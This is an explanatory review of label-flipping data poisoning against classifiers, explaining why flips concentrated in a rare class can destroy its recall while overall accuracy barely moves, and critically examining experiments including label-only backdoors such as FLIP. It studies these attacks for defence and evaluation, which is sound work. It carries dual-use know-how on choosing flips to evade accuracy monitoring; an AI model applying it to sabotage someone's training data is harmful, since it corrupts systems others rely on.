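# Label-flipping poisoning attacks and the vulnerability of rare classes

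## What is a label-flipping attack, and when is a class rare?

A label-flipping attack sabotages a classifier through its training data. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, called classes. It might sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, or traffic recordings into cars, trucks and trams. It learns from labeled examples. The attacker changes some of the labels but leaves the examples themselves alone, so that the trained classifier makes the errors the attacker wants. Label flipping is one kind of data poisoning, the general name for tampering with training data. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines label flipping as a poisoning attack in which the adversary can change only the labels.

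Researchers often give the size of such an attack as a percentage of the whole dataset. That figure can mislead when the attack flips labels in a rare class, one with few examples compared with the others, because a few dozen flips may be under one percent of the dataset but a quarter or half of the class. The main question about rare classes is therefore whether the harm depends on the number of flipped labels, their share of the dataset, or their share of the attacked class.

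### Learning from labels

Training starts from a set of examples, each paired with a label that names its class. The training algorithm runs the examples through the classifier, compares the predictions with the recorded labels, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the disagreement. It then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the loss, and repeats these steps many times. Afterwards the developer checks the classifier on a test set of examples held back from training.

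The recorded label is the only evidence about the true class that this procedure uses. If the recording of a truck is labeled "car", the answer "car" lowers the loss exactly as it would if the label were right. Neural networks can fit many wrong labels, so a close fit to the training set is no sign that its labels are correct. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which networks reached zero training error on completely random labels and then failed on new data.

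A training example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y is its true label. A label flip changes it to (x, y′), where y′ is some other class. With two classes there is only one possible wrong label, but with ten the attacker can pick whichever of the nine is most useful.

### Rare and common classes

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples in two classes, 200 of them rare and 9,800 common. The class share of the rare class, written β, is its fraction of the dataset, 200 / 10,000, or 2%. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, here 9,800 / 200 = 49. Suppose an attacker then flips 98 labels.

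| Divide the 98 flips by | Result | Name of the quantity |
|---|---|---|
| all 10,000 training examples | 0.98% | overall flip rate, p |
| the 9,800 common examples | 1% | within-class flip rate, if all flips come from the common class |
| the 200 rare examples | 49% | within-class flip rate, if all flips come from the rare class |

When every flip comes from one class, the within-class flip rate is p/β, where p is the overall flip rate and β is the class's share of the data. Here it is 0.0098 / 0.02 = 0.49. If p stays fixed, halving β doubles the within-class rate.

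The direction of the flips also matters, because the within-class flip rate describes only the class that loses examples. If the attacker relabels 98 rare examples as common, the developer receives 102 examples labelled rare, all of them correct, and 9,898 labelled common, of which 1% are wrong. If the attacker instead relabels 98 common examples as rare, the within-class flip rate is only 1%, but the developer receives 298 examples labelled rare, and a third of those labels are wrong.

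No fixed cut-off separates rare classes from common ones. A class can be rare relative to the others or rare in absolute terms, and the two are easy to confuse. *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning* (2012) uses *absolute rarity* to mean having too few examples to learn where the class's boundary lies. If the example dataset were a hundred times larger, the rare class would have 20,000 members. Its share would still be 2%, but most learning methods would have plenty of examples to learn from. Weiss's *Mining with Rarity* (2004) also distinguishes rare classes from rare cases, which are small groups of similar examples that can occur within a large class.

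Real datasets can be as lopsided as the invented one. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, worked with about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of them, trucks 2.7% and bicycles 2.3%, which gives an imbalance ratio of roughly 37. The smallest attack flipped 48 truck labels. Dahme reports this as 0.5% of the data and about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. (The two percentages have different bases. The 9,600 recordings include the test data, and if trucks are typical in how many went into training, the overall flip rate was nearer 0.7%.)

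An attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, also flipped 26% of one class. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, examined a set of 1,500 flips, 3% of the training data, and found that 1,297 of them fell on trucks. The two attacks have the same within-class flip rate, but their reported overall flip rates differ sixfold and the numbers of trucks relabelled differ 27-fold. How the attacks rank therefore depends on which figure is used.

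### How deliberate flips differ from honest mistakes

Label noise means wrong labels from any cause, and most of it is unintentional. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes the usual models. In symmetric noise every label has the same chance of being wrong. In class-conditional noise the chance depends on the true class, and in instance-dependent noise it depends on the individual example as well. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) describes typical settings in which crowd workers confuse classes that look alike and doctors misread difficult medical images.

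All of these processes are random, whereas an attacker chooses which labels to flip. If symmetric noise corrupts 0.98% of the labels in the 10,000-example dataset, or 98 labels, it hits on average 96 common examples and 2 rare ones. An attacker can use all 98 flips on the rare class.

An attacker who can choose which labels to flip can also violate an assumption behind much of the theory of label noise. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion*, for instance, requires that for every input, the probabilities of the two possible labelling errors add up to less than one, so that the recorded label still carries some information. Flipping every example of one kind breaks this condition for those examples, even if the rest of the data is clean.

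The term "noisy not at random" does not always mean that an attacker corrupted the labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) reserves it for adversarial corruption, but an earlier taxonomy that the paper discusses uses it for honest errors that depend on the example.

### What the attacker may want

Some attackers want to make the classifier worse at everything. Doing this by flipping labels may require poisoning a large percentage of the data, according to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025). The effect also depends on the classifier. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that flipping labels at a rate of 20% lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear method, by about 7 percentage points on handwritten digits. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees,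 lost no more than 0.75 points on the same digits at any rate from 5% to 20%.

Targeted flips have the narrower aim of making the classifier mistake one class for another while it still works on the rest. Dahme's attack, for example, relabels trucks as cars. *GShield* (2025) calls the class that loses its labels the source class and the false label the target class, whereas Dahme calls trucks, the relabeled class, the target. Below, "targeted class" means the class whose members the attacker wants misclassified.

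An attack can also target a subpopulation, a group of similar inputs that need not match any class. According to NIST, such an attack needs only a small number of poisoned examples, proportional to the size of the group. If that holds generally, it is a reason to measure poisoning as a share of the targeted group rather than of the whole dataset.

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's label whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. Attackers normally install one by stamping the trigger on some training images and relabelling those images. FLIP, the attack that Dey and Islam examined, installs a backdoor by changing only labels. The attacker chooses which labels to flip so that training proceeds as it would have on stamped images. The trigger appears only in inputs given to the trained model.

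### What the attacker may be able to do

Attackers can reach training data by several routes. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes outsiders who leave corrupted data on the web for collectors to find from those who can send samples directly to whoever assembles the dataset. An insider or a dishonest annotation company may have write access to the label file. In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server, so each participant has complete control over its own labels.

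Strictly speaking, label flipping changes the labels of existing examples. NIST's glossary entry fits this definition, but the longer NIST taxonomy also uses the term for inserting new samples that carry the attacker's label. The arithmetic depends on whether the attacker can relabel existing examples or only add new ones with false labels.

An attacker who can relabel existing data needs fewer poisoned examples than one who can only add data. Relabelling 98 of the 200 rare examples leaves 98 false labels against 102 true ones, because each flip adds a false label and removes a true one. An attacker who can only add data leaves all 200 true labels in place, and so needs about 192 new rare-looking examples labelled common to reach the same ratio. Studies that add mislabelled data and studies that relabel existing data can therefore report the same number of poisoned examples for attacks of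 quite different strength.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the training data and the learning method in full, and in a black-box attack they know little or nothing of either. This knowledge matters most for choosing which labels to flip. An attacker who relabels trucks at random only needs to be able to recognise a truck.

### Measuring the damage

The basic record of a classifier's errors is the confusion matrix, a table that counts test examples by true class and predicted class. Suppose a poisoned classifier faces 1,000 test examples with the same class shares as before, 20 rare and 980 common, and answers like this:

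| | Predicted rare | Predicted common |
|---|---|---|
| Truly rare | 8 | 12 |
| Truly common | 4 | 976 |

Accuracy, the fraction of all answers that are right, is 984 / 1,000, or 98.4%. A classifier that always answered "common" would recognise no rare examples and still have an accuracy of 98%. Recall is the fraction of a class's true members that the classifier recognises, and for the rare class it is 8 / 20, or 40%. Precision is the fraction of the examples assigned to a class that truly belong to it, and for the rare class it is 8 / 12, or 67%. With only 20 rare test examples, each one moves recall by 5 percentage points, so small differences in the recall of a rare class often mean little.

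The attack success rate is the fraction of targeted test inputs that receive the label the attacker wanted. Here it is 12 / 20, or 60%, if the attacker wanted rare examples to be classified as common. For a backdoor, the rate includes only inputs that carry the trigger.

An attack's success rate has to be compared with a baseline, because a classifier trained on clean labels makes some of the same errors. Dey and Islam trained such a model, and it classified 0.1% of triggered truck images as deer and 6.1% of triggered dog images as cats. A 6% success rate would therefore be evidence of an effect for the trucks but not for the dogs.

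### A short history

Research on poisoning began in computer security. NIST dates the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a widely used filter that learns how strongly each word suggests spam. They sent it messages filled with words from ordinary mail, so that after retraining the filter treated those words as signs of spam. With 101 such messages added to a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. This was a forerunner of label flipping rather than a case of it, because the attack messages were new and were correctly labeled "spam". The attack's apparent size also depends on whether messages or words are counted. By Nelson and colleagues' count, 204 attack messages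 were 2% of the mail but contained more than six times as many words as the entire original dataset.

Research on label flipping itself followed in 2011 with *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A year later, *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, treated the attack as an optimisation problem of finding the flips within a given budget that do the most damage. On artificial data with 100 training examples, 20 random flips hardly changed the error rate, while 20 chosen flips raised it from 3.2% to 32.4% in one case and from 5.1% to 40.8% in another. The experiments drew equal numbers from both classes, so they did not test the effect of rarity. Later attacks mostly targeted neural networks.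 BadNets (2017), the first backdoor poisoning attack, altered both images and labels, while FLIP (2023) altered only labels. Label flipping in federated learning has since become a separate research topic, partly because, as *AntiFLipper* (2025) points out, a participant who trains on flipped labels can send the server updates of ordinary size.

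## Why can a few wrong labels do more harm when the class is rare?

In the example dataset of 10,000, 98 flips are 1% of the common class or 49% of the rare one. The simplest case for seeing how this affects a classifier has unlimited data in the same proportions and an attacker who relabels random members of a class. Some of the harm to rare classes appears even in this case. The rest depends on small samples, flips aimed at one kind of example, and the corrections that developers apply to help rare classes.

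### How flips move the decision threshold

Let η (eta) be the probability that a given input truly belongs to the rare class. If trucks are the rare class and 70 of every 100 recordings with a certain sound come from trucks, then η is 0.7 for that sound. A classifier that maximizes accuracy predicts the rare class whenever η is above 0.5.

The developer has only the recorded labels to estimate η from. Suppose the attacker relabels a fraction a of the rare examples as common and a fraction b of the common examples as rare. An input can now carry the label "rare" for two reasons. It may be rare and have kept its label, with probability (1 − a)η, or it may be common and have received a false one, with probability b(1 − η). Adding the two gives

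observed probability of "rare" = (1 − a − b)η + b.

A classifier trained on the flipped labels answers "rare" when this quantity is above 0.5. As Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed, that happens when

η > (0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b),

as long as a and b add up to less than one.

If the attacker relabels 98 rare examples as common, a is 0.49 and b is 0, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.51, or 0.98. Inputs with a 90% chance of being rare now fall below the threshold, because only 46% of them still carry the label "rare". If the attacker instead relabels 98 common examples as rare, a is 0 and b is 0.01, and the threshold falls only to 0.49 / 0.99, or 0.495. In a balanced dataset with 5,000 examples of each class, relabeling 98 examples from one class would move the threshold only to 0.51.

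The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset or the overall flip rate, so under ideal conditions rarity matters only because a few flips can produce a large value of a. The threshold also rises faster as flips accumulate. With clean labels, the classifier predicts "rare" when the odds in favour are better than 1 to 1. The required odds rise to 2 to 1 after 50 flips, 5 to 1 after 80, and 50 to 1 after 98. After 100 flips, which is half the class, the classifier never predicts "rare". Reaching the same point for the common class would take 4,900 flips.

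How much recall this costs depends on how far the classes overlap. Suppose the classifier sees a single number for each input, and this number follows a bell curve of the same width in both classes. The formula then gives the rare-class recall of the most accurate possible classifier:

| Distance between the class averages, in standard deviations | Recall with clean labels | Recall after 98 flips from rare to common | Recall after 98 flips from common to rare |
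|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 14% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 85% |
| 6 | 99% | 96% | 99% |

The same flips do far more harm where the classes overlap. If the classes did not overlap at all, every η would be 0 or 1, and 98 flips would change nothing.

With more than two classes, the harm also depends on which wrong labels the attacker chooses. Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, calculated that with ten classes and errors spread evenly over all the wrong labels, the best possible classifier stays accurate until 90% of the labels are wrong. Until then, the true label is still the most frequent one for each kind of input. This limit, which they call the tipping point, can be as low as 50% when all the errors in a class use the same wrong label. An attacker therefore does more harm by relabelling trucks only as cars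 than by spreading the false labels over several classes.

### When the best classifier stays the same

Classifiers built for accuracy use a threshold of 0.5. Developers who care about a rare class may instead judge a classifier by its balanced error, the average of the error rates of the two classes. The classifier with the lowest balanced error labels an input "rare" when η is above β, the share of the rare class (here 0.02), which means the input is more likely than average to be rare.

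Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that random flips within each class leave this classifier unchanged. Let u be the fraction of the examples labelled "rare" that are truly common, and v the fraction of those labelled "common" that are truly rare. Then for any classifier,

balanced error measured on flipped labels = (1 − u − v) × true balanced error + (u + v) / 2.

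After 98 flips from common to rare, u is 98 / 298, or 0.33, and v is 0. The measured balanced error is then 0.67 times the true balanced error, plus 0.16. The measured value is a poor estimate of the true one, but it keeps all classifiers in the right order, so the best classifier on the flipped labels is also the best on the true labels.

The thresholds lead to the same conclusion, because an input on the borderline before the attack is still there after it. After 98 flips from rare to common, the recorded share of the rare class falls from 0.02 to 0.0102. For an input with η = 0.02, the observed probability also falls to 0.0102 (0.51 × 0.02).

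When the class averages are 4 standard deviations apart, the classifier with the lowest balanced error recognises 98% of rare examples both before and after the attack. But it also classifies 2.3% of common examples as rare, and common examples are so numerous that more than half of its "rare" predictions are wrong.

Random flips also leave the ranking of inputs intact, because an input with a higher η always has a higher observed probability. A developer who knew a and b could therefore repair an accuracy-based classifier by moving the cut-off on the observed probability from 0.5 to (1 − a + b) / 2, which is 0.255 after 98 flips from rare to common. But developers rarely know a and b. Menon and colleagues proved that when the corruption can take any form, balanced error is essentially the only error measure that a developer can minimise without knowing them.

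The invariance result assumes two classes, unlimited data, and flips that are random within each class. If a few flips badly damage a rare class, either the classifier makes ordinary accuracy-based decisions, the sample is small, or the flips are not random.

### Flips concentrated in one region

Suppose the 200 rare examples are recordings of trucks, 98 made in rain and 102 in dry weather, and that trucks have a distinctive sound in rain. The attacker relabels exactly the 98 rainy recordings as cars. The within-class flip rate is still 49%, but it is 100% for trucks in rain and zero for trucks in dry weather. Every recording with the distinctive sound is now labeled "car", so a classifier trained on these labels predicts "car" for that sound, whether it is trained to maximize accuracy or to minimize balanced error. A hundred times more data with the same pattern of flips would not change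 this.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, studied this problem with a quantity they call relative signal strength. With two classes, it is

(observed probability − 0.5) / (η − 0.5),

or zero if the result is negative. It is zero wherever the best prediction from the flipped labels differs from the best prediction from the true ones. If a share ε of all inputs lies in such a region, then in the worst case no method that learns only from the flipped labels can avoid an extra error of ε/2, however much data it has. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, also derived a worst-case floor, proportional to the noise level.

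Both lower bounds count errors over all inputs, so they look small when the damaged group is rare. The rainy trucks are 0.98% of the data, so the unavoidable extra error is 0.49% of all inputs. But after the attack, a classifier that used to recognise all of the rainy trucks misses 49% of them.

To change how an accuracy-based classifier labels a region, an attacker must flip more than half of the labels there, which means 50 flips for the rainy trucks. Few flips are enough in a rare class because its regions contain few examples, but this is also true of a small, distinctive group inside a common class. The damage also depends on where the flips are. Oyen and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that flips did the most damage when they created false class boundaries far from the true ones. Accuracy could then fall substantially at noise levels far below the tipping points for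 random flips, even with recent training methods designed for noisy labels.

### Small samples and memorised examples

Random flips also become dangerous when data are scarce. Suppose an attacker relabels 50 of the 200 rare examples at random, and a classifier predicts the majority label in each region. With unlimited data, 25% of the rare class's labels would be wrong in every region, so the classifier would still be right wherever the classes do not overlap. With 200 examples, some regions contain just one or a few, and chance can make most of their labels wrong. The classifier will be wrong in about 25% of the regions that contain one rare example, 16% of those with three, 10% of those with five, and 2% of those with fifteen. If the attacker flips 50 common examples instead, the classifier is wrong in only 0.5% of the regions with one common example, and almost never in regions with more.

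This may partly explain why Dahme's attack on trucks succeeded. Under ideal conditions, relabelling 26% of a class would raise a two-class threshold only to 0.68, which hardly accounts for a near-total loss of the class. But Dahme had only about 182 trucks to train on.

The theory also gives a rough estimate of how much more data is needed when labels are flipped. After 98 random flips from rare to common, an unmistakable truck (η = 1) has an observed probability of 0.51. This is 0.01 above 0.5, compared with 0.5 above it without the flips, so the relative signal strength is 0.02. In the worst-case bound of Zhu and colleagues, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows with the inverse square of the signal strength, so a signal of 0.02 requires 2,500 times as many examples. After 98 flips in the other direction, the signal for an unmistakable car is 0.98, which requires about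 4% more examples.

Flipped labels do less harm when the goal is low balanced error. Menon and colleagues give an upper bound on how far a trained classifier's balanced error can exceed the best possible, based on how well it has learned the flipped labels. In the running example, 98 flips from rare to common roughly double this bound, while 98 flips from common to rare raise it by about 1%. Losing rare-class labels therefore weakens the guarantee for a trained classifier, although the ideal classifier for balanced error does not change.

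A majority vote within regions is a crude model of a neural network, but networks do rely heavily on isolated examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why by treating each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. Many of these are so rare that the training set contains only one example of them, and a learner often cannot work out that example's label from the rest of the data. It also cannot tell whether the example is an outlier or represents a group that makes up about 1/n of all inputs, where n is the number of training examples. If it represents such a group, similar inputs will probably turn up again and memorising the label will help. Memorising an outlier's label does little harm, so the learner does best to memorise all such labels.

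Feldman's memorisation score is the difference in how often a classifier gives an example its recorded label when trained with that example and when trained without it. He also proved that a learner loses accuracy for each isolated example it fails to fit. In one of his calculations, 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and a learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

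The argument also applies when some labels are wrong. The learner does best to memorise the recorded label of an isolated example as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other, even though it will memorise some false labels this way. In a well-populated group, the learner can infer the correct label from the other members, and memorising a wrong one can be harmful. Feldman's model does not include an attacker, but it suggests why one would succeed. A learning method that copes well with occasional accidental errors will also memorise a false label on the only example of its kind, and then apply it to similar inputs.

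Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets containing 70% of the data, then compared the networks trained with a given example to those trained without it. Leaving out each example in turn would have taken millions of training runs. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size.

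They then looked for test images that depended on individual training images. They counted a pair if the network had memorised the training image (a score of at least 0.25) and if training on it raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended on only one training image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike.

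These results support the mechanism but show its limits. The 1,462 images with this dependence were only 2.9% of the test set. Memorisation also played a much smaller part on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with many similar examples in each class. Feldman and Zhang removed training examples rather than flipping their labels. A flip ought to do more harm than a removal, but they did not measure how much more. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets.

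*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that networks can combine what they have memorised from separate rare examples. If so, a false label might also affect inputs outside the flipped example's group that share only one feature with it. According to *Conformal-in-the-Loop for Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data* (2024), models trained on a rare class with some wrong labels may also treat its difficult but correctly labelled examples as noise.

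A class with few examples has fewer chances to include several of each kind, so its examples are more likely to be isolated. There are exceptions. Two hundred nearly identical recordings of trucks would support one another well even if the class were rare, and a common class can contain many one-of-a-kind examples.

### How class weights multiply a false label

A common remedy for imbalance is to weight each training example in inverse proportion to the recorded size of its class. With clean labels, each rare example then counts 49 times as much as a common one. After 98 flips from common to rare, the dataset has 298 examples labelled "rare" and 9,702 labelled "common", so each of the 98 false labels counts as much as about 33 correct labels in the common class.

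Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* that weights can amplify wrong rare-class labels in this way. They also point out that cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, keeps pushing the network towards a recorded label even when the network confidently predicts a different one.

The harm from the extra weight depends on which examples are flipped. Inverse-frequency weighting in effect trains for balanced error, so with unlimited data and random flips it produces the same classifier as before the attack. Although a false label may count 33 times as much as a correct one, the common class has 99 correct labels for every false one.

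An attacker can overcome this margin by concentrating the flips. Without weights, 98 false labels can outnumber the correct ones in a region of at most 195 examples. With weights, false labels need to make up only about 3% of a region to outweigh the correct ones, so 98 flips are enough for a region of nearly 3,300 examples, a third of the common class, if the attacker spreads them evenly.

Weights have the opposite effect on flips from rare to common. After 98 such flips, the recorded counts are 102 rare and 9,898 common, so each remaining rare label counts 97 times as much as a false "common" label and can outweigh dozens of them nearby. This protection fails only where no correct rare label is left, as with the rainy trucks.

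All these figures describe an example's weight in the loss, which can differ greatly from its effect on the trained network. Once a large network has fitted every training label, little loss remains for the weights to scale. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that class weights had less effect on how often networks chose each class as training went on. Some effect remained in one family of networks, ResNets, after 1,000 passes through the data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading in networks trained to tell cats from dogs.

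In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain the pattern by the order in which networks learn to tell classes apart. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. Without re-weighting the loss, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40 of training, and common from rare classes by step 150. It began to distinguish the two rare classes only around step 183. With re-weighting, it improved on all the classes together by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, re-weighting changes how fast the network learns each distinction but not the final result.

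The 33-fold weight therefore matters most when training is short, as it often is. Byrd and Lipton note that developers typically fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes through the data, whereas BERT models with extreme class weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Longer training doesn't solve the problem, because a network that eventually fits every label also fits the false ones, with or without weights.

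Some developers balance the classes by discarding common examples instead. Byrd and Lipton found that this subsampling, unlike weighting, noticeably affected the networks' answers. After 98 flips from common to rare, a developer who subsamples keeps 298 examples with each label, and the false labels rise from 1% of the training set to 16%. After 98 flips from rare to common, the developer keeps 102 examples with each label. On average, only one of the 98 false labels remains, but the rare class has lost nearly half its examples.

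### Why overall accuracy hides the damage

Accuracy is the average of the recalls of all classes, with each class weighted by its share of the test set. If an attack lowers the recall of the rare class from r to r′ and changes nothing else, accuracy falls by β(r − r′), where β is the rare class's share. The largest possible fall is βr, which occurs when the classifier no longer recognises any member of the class. If the class makes up 2% of the test set and its recall was 85% before the attack, accuracy can fall by at most 1.7 percentage points.

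The actual fall can be smaller still, because a classifier that predicts "rare" less often also makes fewer mistakes on common examples. When the class averages are 4 standard deviations apart, flipping 98 labels from rare to common reduces the rare class's recall by 33 points. This alone would lower accuracy by 0.66 points, but fewer mistakes on the common class add back 0.14 points, so accuracy falls from 99.55% to 99.04%.

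Dahme published a similar bound, that a targeted attack can lower accuracy by at most β, and states that it holds "regardless of architecture or attack method". The bound holds only under two conditions that the published version omits. One is that the test set has the same mix of classes as the training set, since Dahme defines β as a share of the training data. On a test set with equal numbers of rare and common examples, an attack that cut the rare class's recall from 85% to zero would lower accuracy by 42.5 percentage points.

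The other condition is that the classifier does no worse on the remaining classes, and the attack method can affect whether this holds. With class weights, 98 concentrated flips from common to rare could make a classifier misclassify a third of the common class as rare. If β is 2%, accuracy would then fall by about 33 points.

The bound limits how far accuracy can fall, but whether a developer notices the fall depends on the size of the test set and on how much accuracy normally varies between training runs. The bound therefore doesn't prove Dahme's conclusion that the damage is "provably invisible" to accuracy monitoring. A fall of 1.7 points means 17 more errors in a test set of 1,000 and 170 more in one of 10,000. Dahme's smallest attack left accuracy unchanged at 87.6%. Losing a class that the model had recognised well would lower accuracy unless other classes improved, so either the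 clean model recognised few trucks to begin with, or the poisoned one gained about as much on other classes as it lost on trucks.

Recall on the rare class measures the loss directly if the test labels are correct. But if an attacker alters the dataset before the developer sets aside the test examples, the attacker will have flipped some of the test labels too. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 test examples are rare, and the attacker has relabelled 10 of those 20 as common. A classifier that always answers "common" would then appear to be 99% accurate, when its true accuracy is 98%.

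## What have experiments on rare classes and small groups found?

Experiments show that a few dozen or a few hundred false labels can make a classifier fail on a small group of inputs while its overall accuracy hardly changes. The evidence that rarity itself makes a group easy to attack is weaker. The most striking result for a rare class has a doubtful baseline, and the clearest comparison of imbalance ratios used backdoors instead of plain label flips. In one large set of experiments, the smallest groups were the hardest to damage.

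### Random flips in balanced data

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* provides a useful comparison because its label flips fell evenly on balanced classes. The researchers took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two balanced datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They replaced a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones, then trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest on the resulting data.

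The experiments measured both accuracy and macro-F1. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so every class counts equally however few members it has.

Accuracy and macro-F1 fell by nearly the same amount. With 20% of the clothing labels flipped, logistic regression lost 5.00 percentage points of accuracy and 4.94 points of macro-F1. The two losses differed by at most 0.2 points across all 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and flip rate. Balanced classes and random flips should produce this pattern, because about the same share of labels is then flipped in every class.

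An attack on a rare class should lower macro-F1 much more than accuracy. Suppose a dataset has six classes and a classifier stops recognising one that makes up 2.7% of the test set. If that class had a recall and an F1 score of 85% before the attack, macro-F1 falls by about 14 points. Accuracy falls by no more than 2.3 points, provided the other classes do no worse.

The researchers used a single random seed, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. That variation was probably not negligible, because on the clothing pictures the support vector machine lost 6.6 points of accuracy with 10% of the labels flipped but only 6.0 points with 20%.

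### Trucks relabelled as cars

Dahme tested plain label flips in a rare class on the Melbourne vehicle recordings. A small neural network learned to sort spectrograms, which are images of how a sound's frequencies change over time, into six kinds of vehicle. Dahme relabelled randomly chosen truck recordings as cars and trained the network three times for each number of flips.

| Truck labels flipped | Share of the roughly 182 training trucks | Test trucks classified as cars | Overall accuracy |
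|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 0% | 87.6% |
| 48 | 26% | 95.7% | 87.6% |
| 96 | 53% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| 192 | more than 100% | 95.7% | 86.4% |

Taken at face value, the figures show that 48 flips stopped the model from recognizing the class without changing its overall accuracy. This is far more damage than the noisy-label formula predicts. The small number of trucks in the training data could explain part of the difference, but the figures have other problems.

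The published averages and confidence intervals match a test set of only 39 trucks. That would mean the three networks trained with 48 flips classified 36, 38 and 38 of them as cars, so the difference between 95.7% and 94.9% is one decision out of 117. Even with so few trucks, the effect would be unmistakable if the clean network had recognised most of them.

Dahme's clean network may not have recognised many trucks in the first place. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, so a program that always answers "car" is only 3.2 points less accurate than that network. A network that recognised every car, half of the trams and nothing else would also score about 87.6%. The unchanged accuracy is further evidence. The 39 trucks in the test set are 15% of all the trucks, which suggests a test set of about 1,440 recordings. If the network had stopped recognising 37 trucks, its accuracy would have fallen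 by 2.6 points, unless other classes improved.

Dahme reports that the clean network classified about 0% of trucks as cars, but gives no confidence interval and no recall for trucks. The clean network may still have recognised few trucks, if it mistook the others for buses or trams. The flips would then have changed one wrong prediction into another. That would still help an attacker who wants trucks to pass as cars, but the network would not have lost a class it could previously recognise.

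The damage also didn't grow with the number of flips. By the formula, 96 flips should eliminate the class and 48 should not, but the network classified almost every truck as a car in both cases. This would be expected if the network had hardly learned the class in the first place, though it would also fit a class so small that losing a quarter of its labels is enough to make the network fail on it.

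The largest attack is impossible as Dahme describes it, because it supposedly relabelled 192 trucks and the training set holds only about 182. Perhaps the program flipped every truck label it could find. In that case the network could not have learned to use the label "truck", yet it classified no more trucks as cars than the networks trained with 48 flips did. Its accuracy was 1.2 points lower than theirs, or about 17 recordings, and since the results for trucks were the same, that loss must have come from other vehicles. Accuracy in this experiment could therefore change by a point for reasons unrelated to how many trucks the network recognised.

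Dahme also tried a backdoor, stamping a small white square on the 48 relabelled spectrograms. The resulting network classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars, with or without the square. Dahme calls this "trigger-dominance collapse" and attributes it to having too few clean trucks for the network to learn a coherent representation of the class. But the square would also make no difference if the clean network already misclassified most trucks as cars.

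A confusion matrix for the clean network would resolve much of this uncertainty. Dahme's smallest attack already had the full effect, so runs with 5, 10 and 20 flips would help show how many it takes to cause damage. Deleting 48 trucks from the training set instead of relabelling them would help separate the harm of false labels from the harm of having fewer true ones. Dahme acknowledges that the small size of the class partly explains the high success rate and that the experiment covered only one network design.

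### Backdoors at different imbalance ratios

Repeating the same attack at different imbalance ratios is a better test of rarity than using a single imbalanced dataset. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for backdoors in *RPP*. Their evidence about plain label flips is indirect, because the attacker altered the images as well as the labels, and the attack counted as successful if the network responded to the trigger. A network can learn to respond to the trigger and still recognise ordinary members of the rare classes.

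Balanced classes do not prevent backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* describes an attack that stamped a trigger on 5% of the training images and relabelled them. Every classifier then gave the attacker's label to at least 96.7% of triggered test images. Lin and colleagues asked whether imbalance lets an attacker succeed with much less poisoned data.

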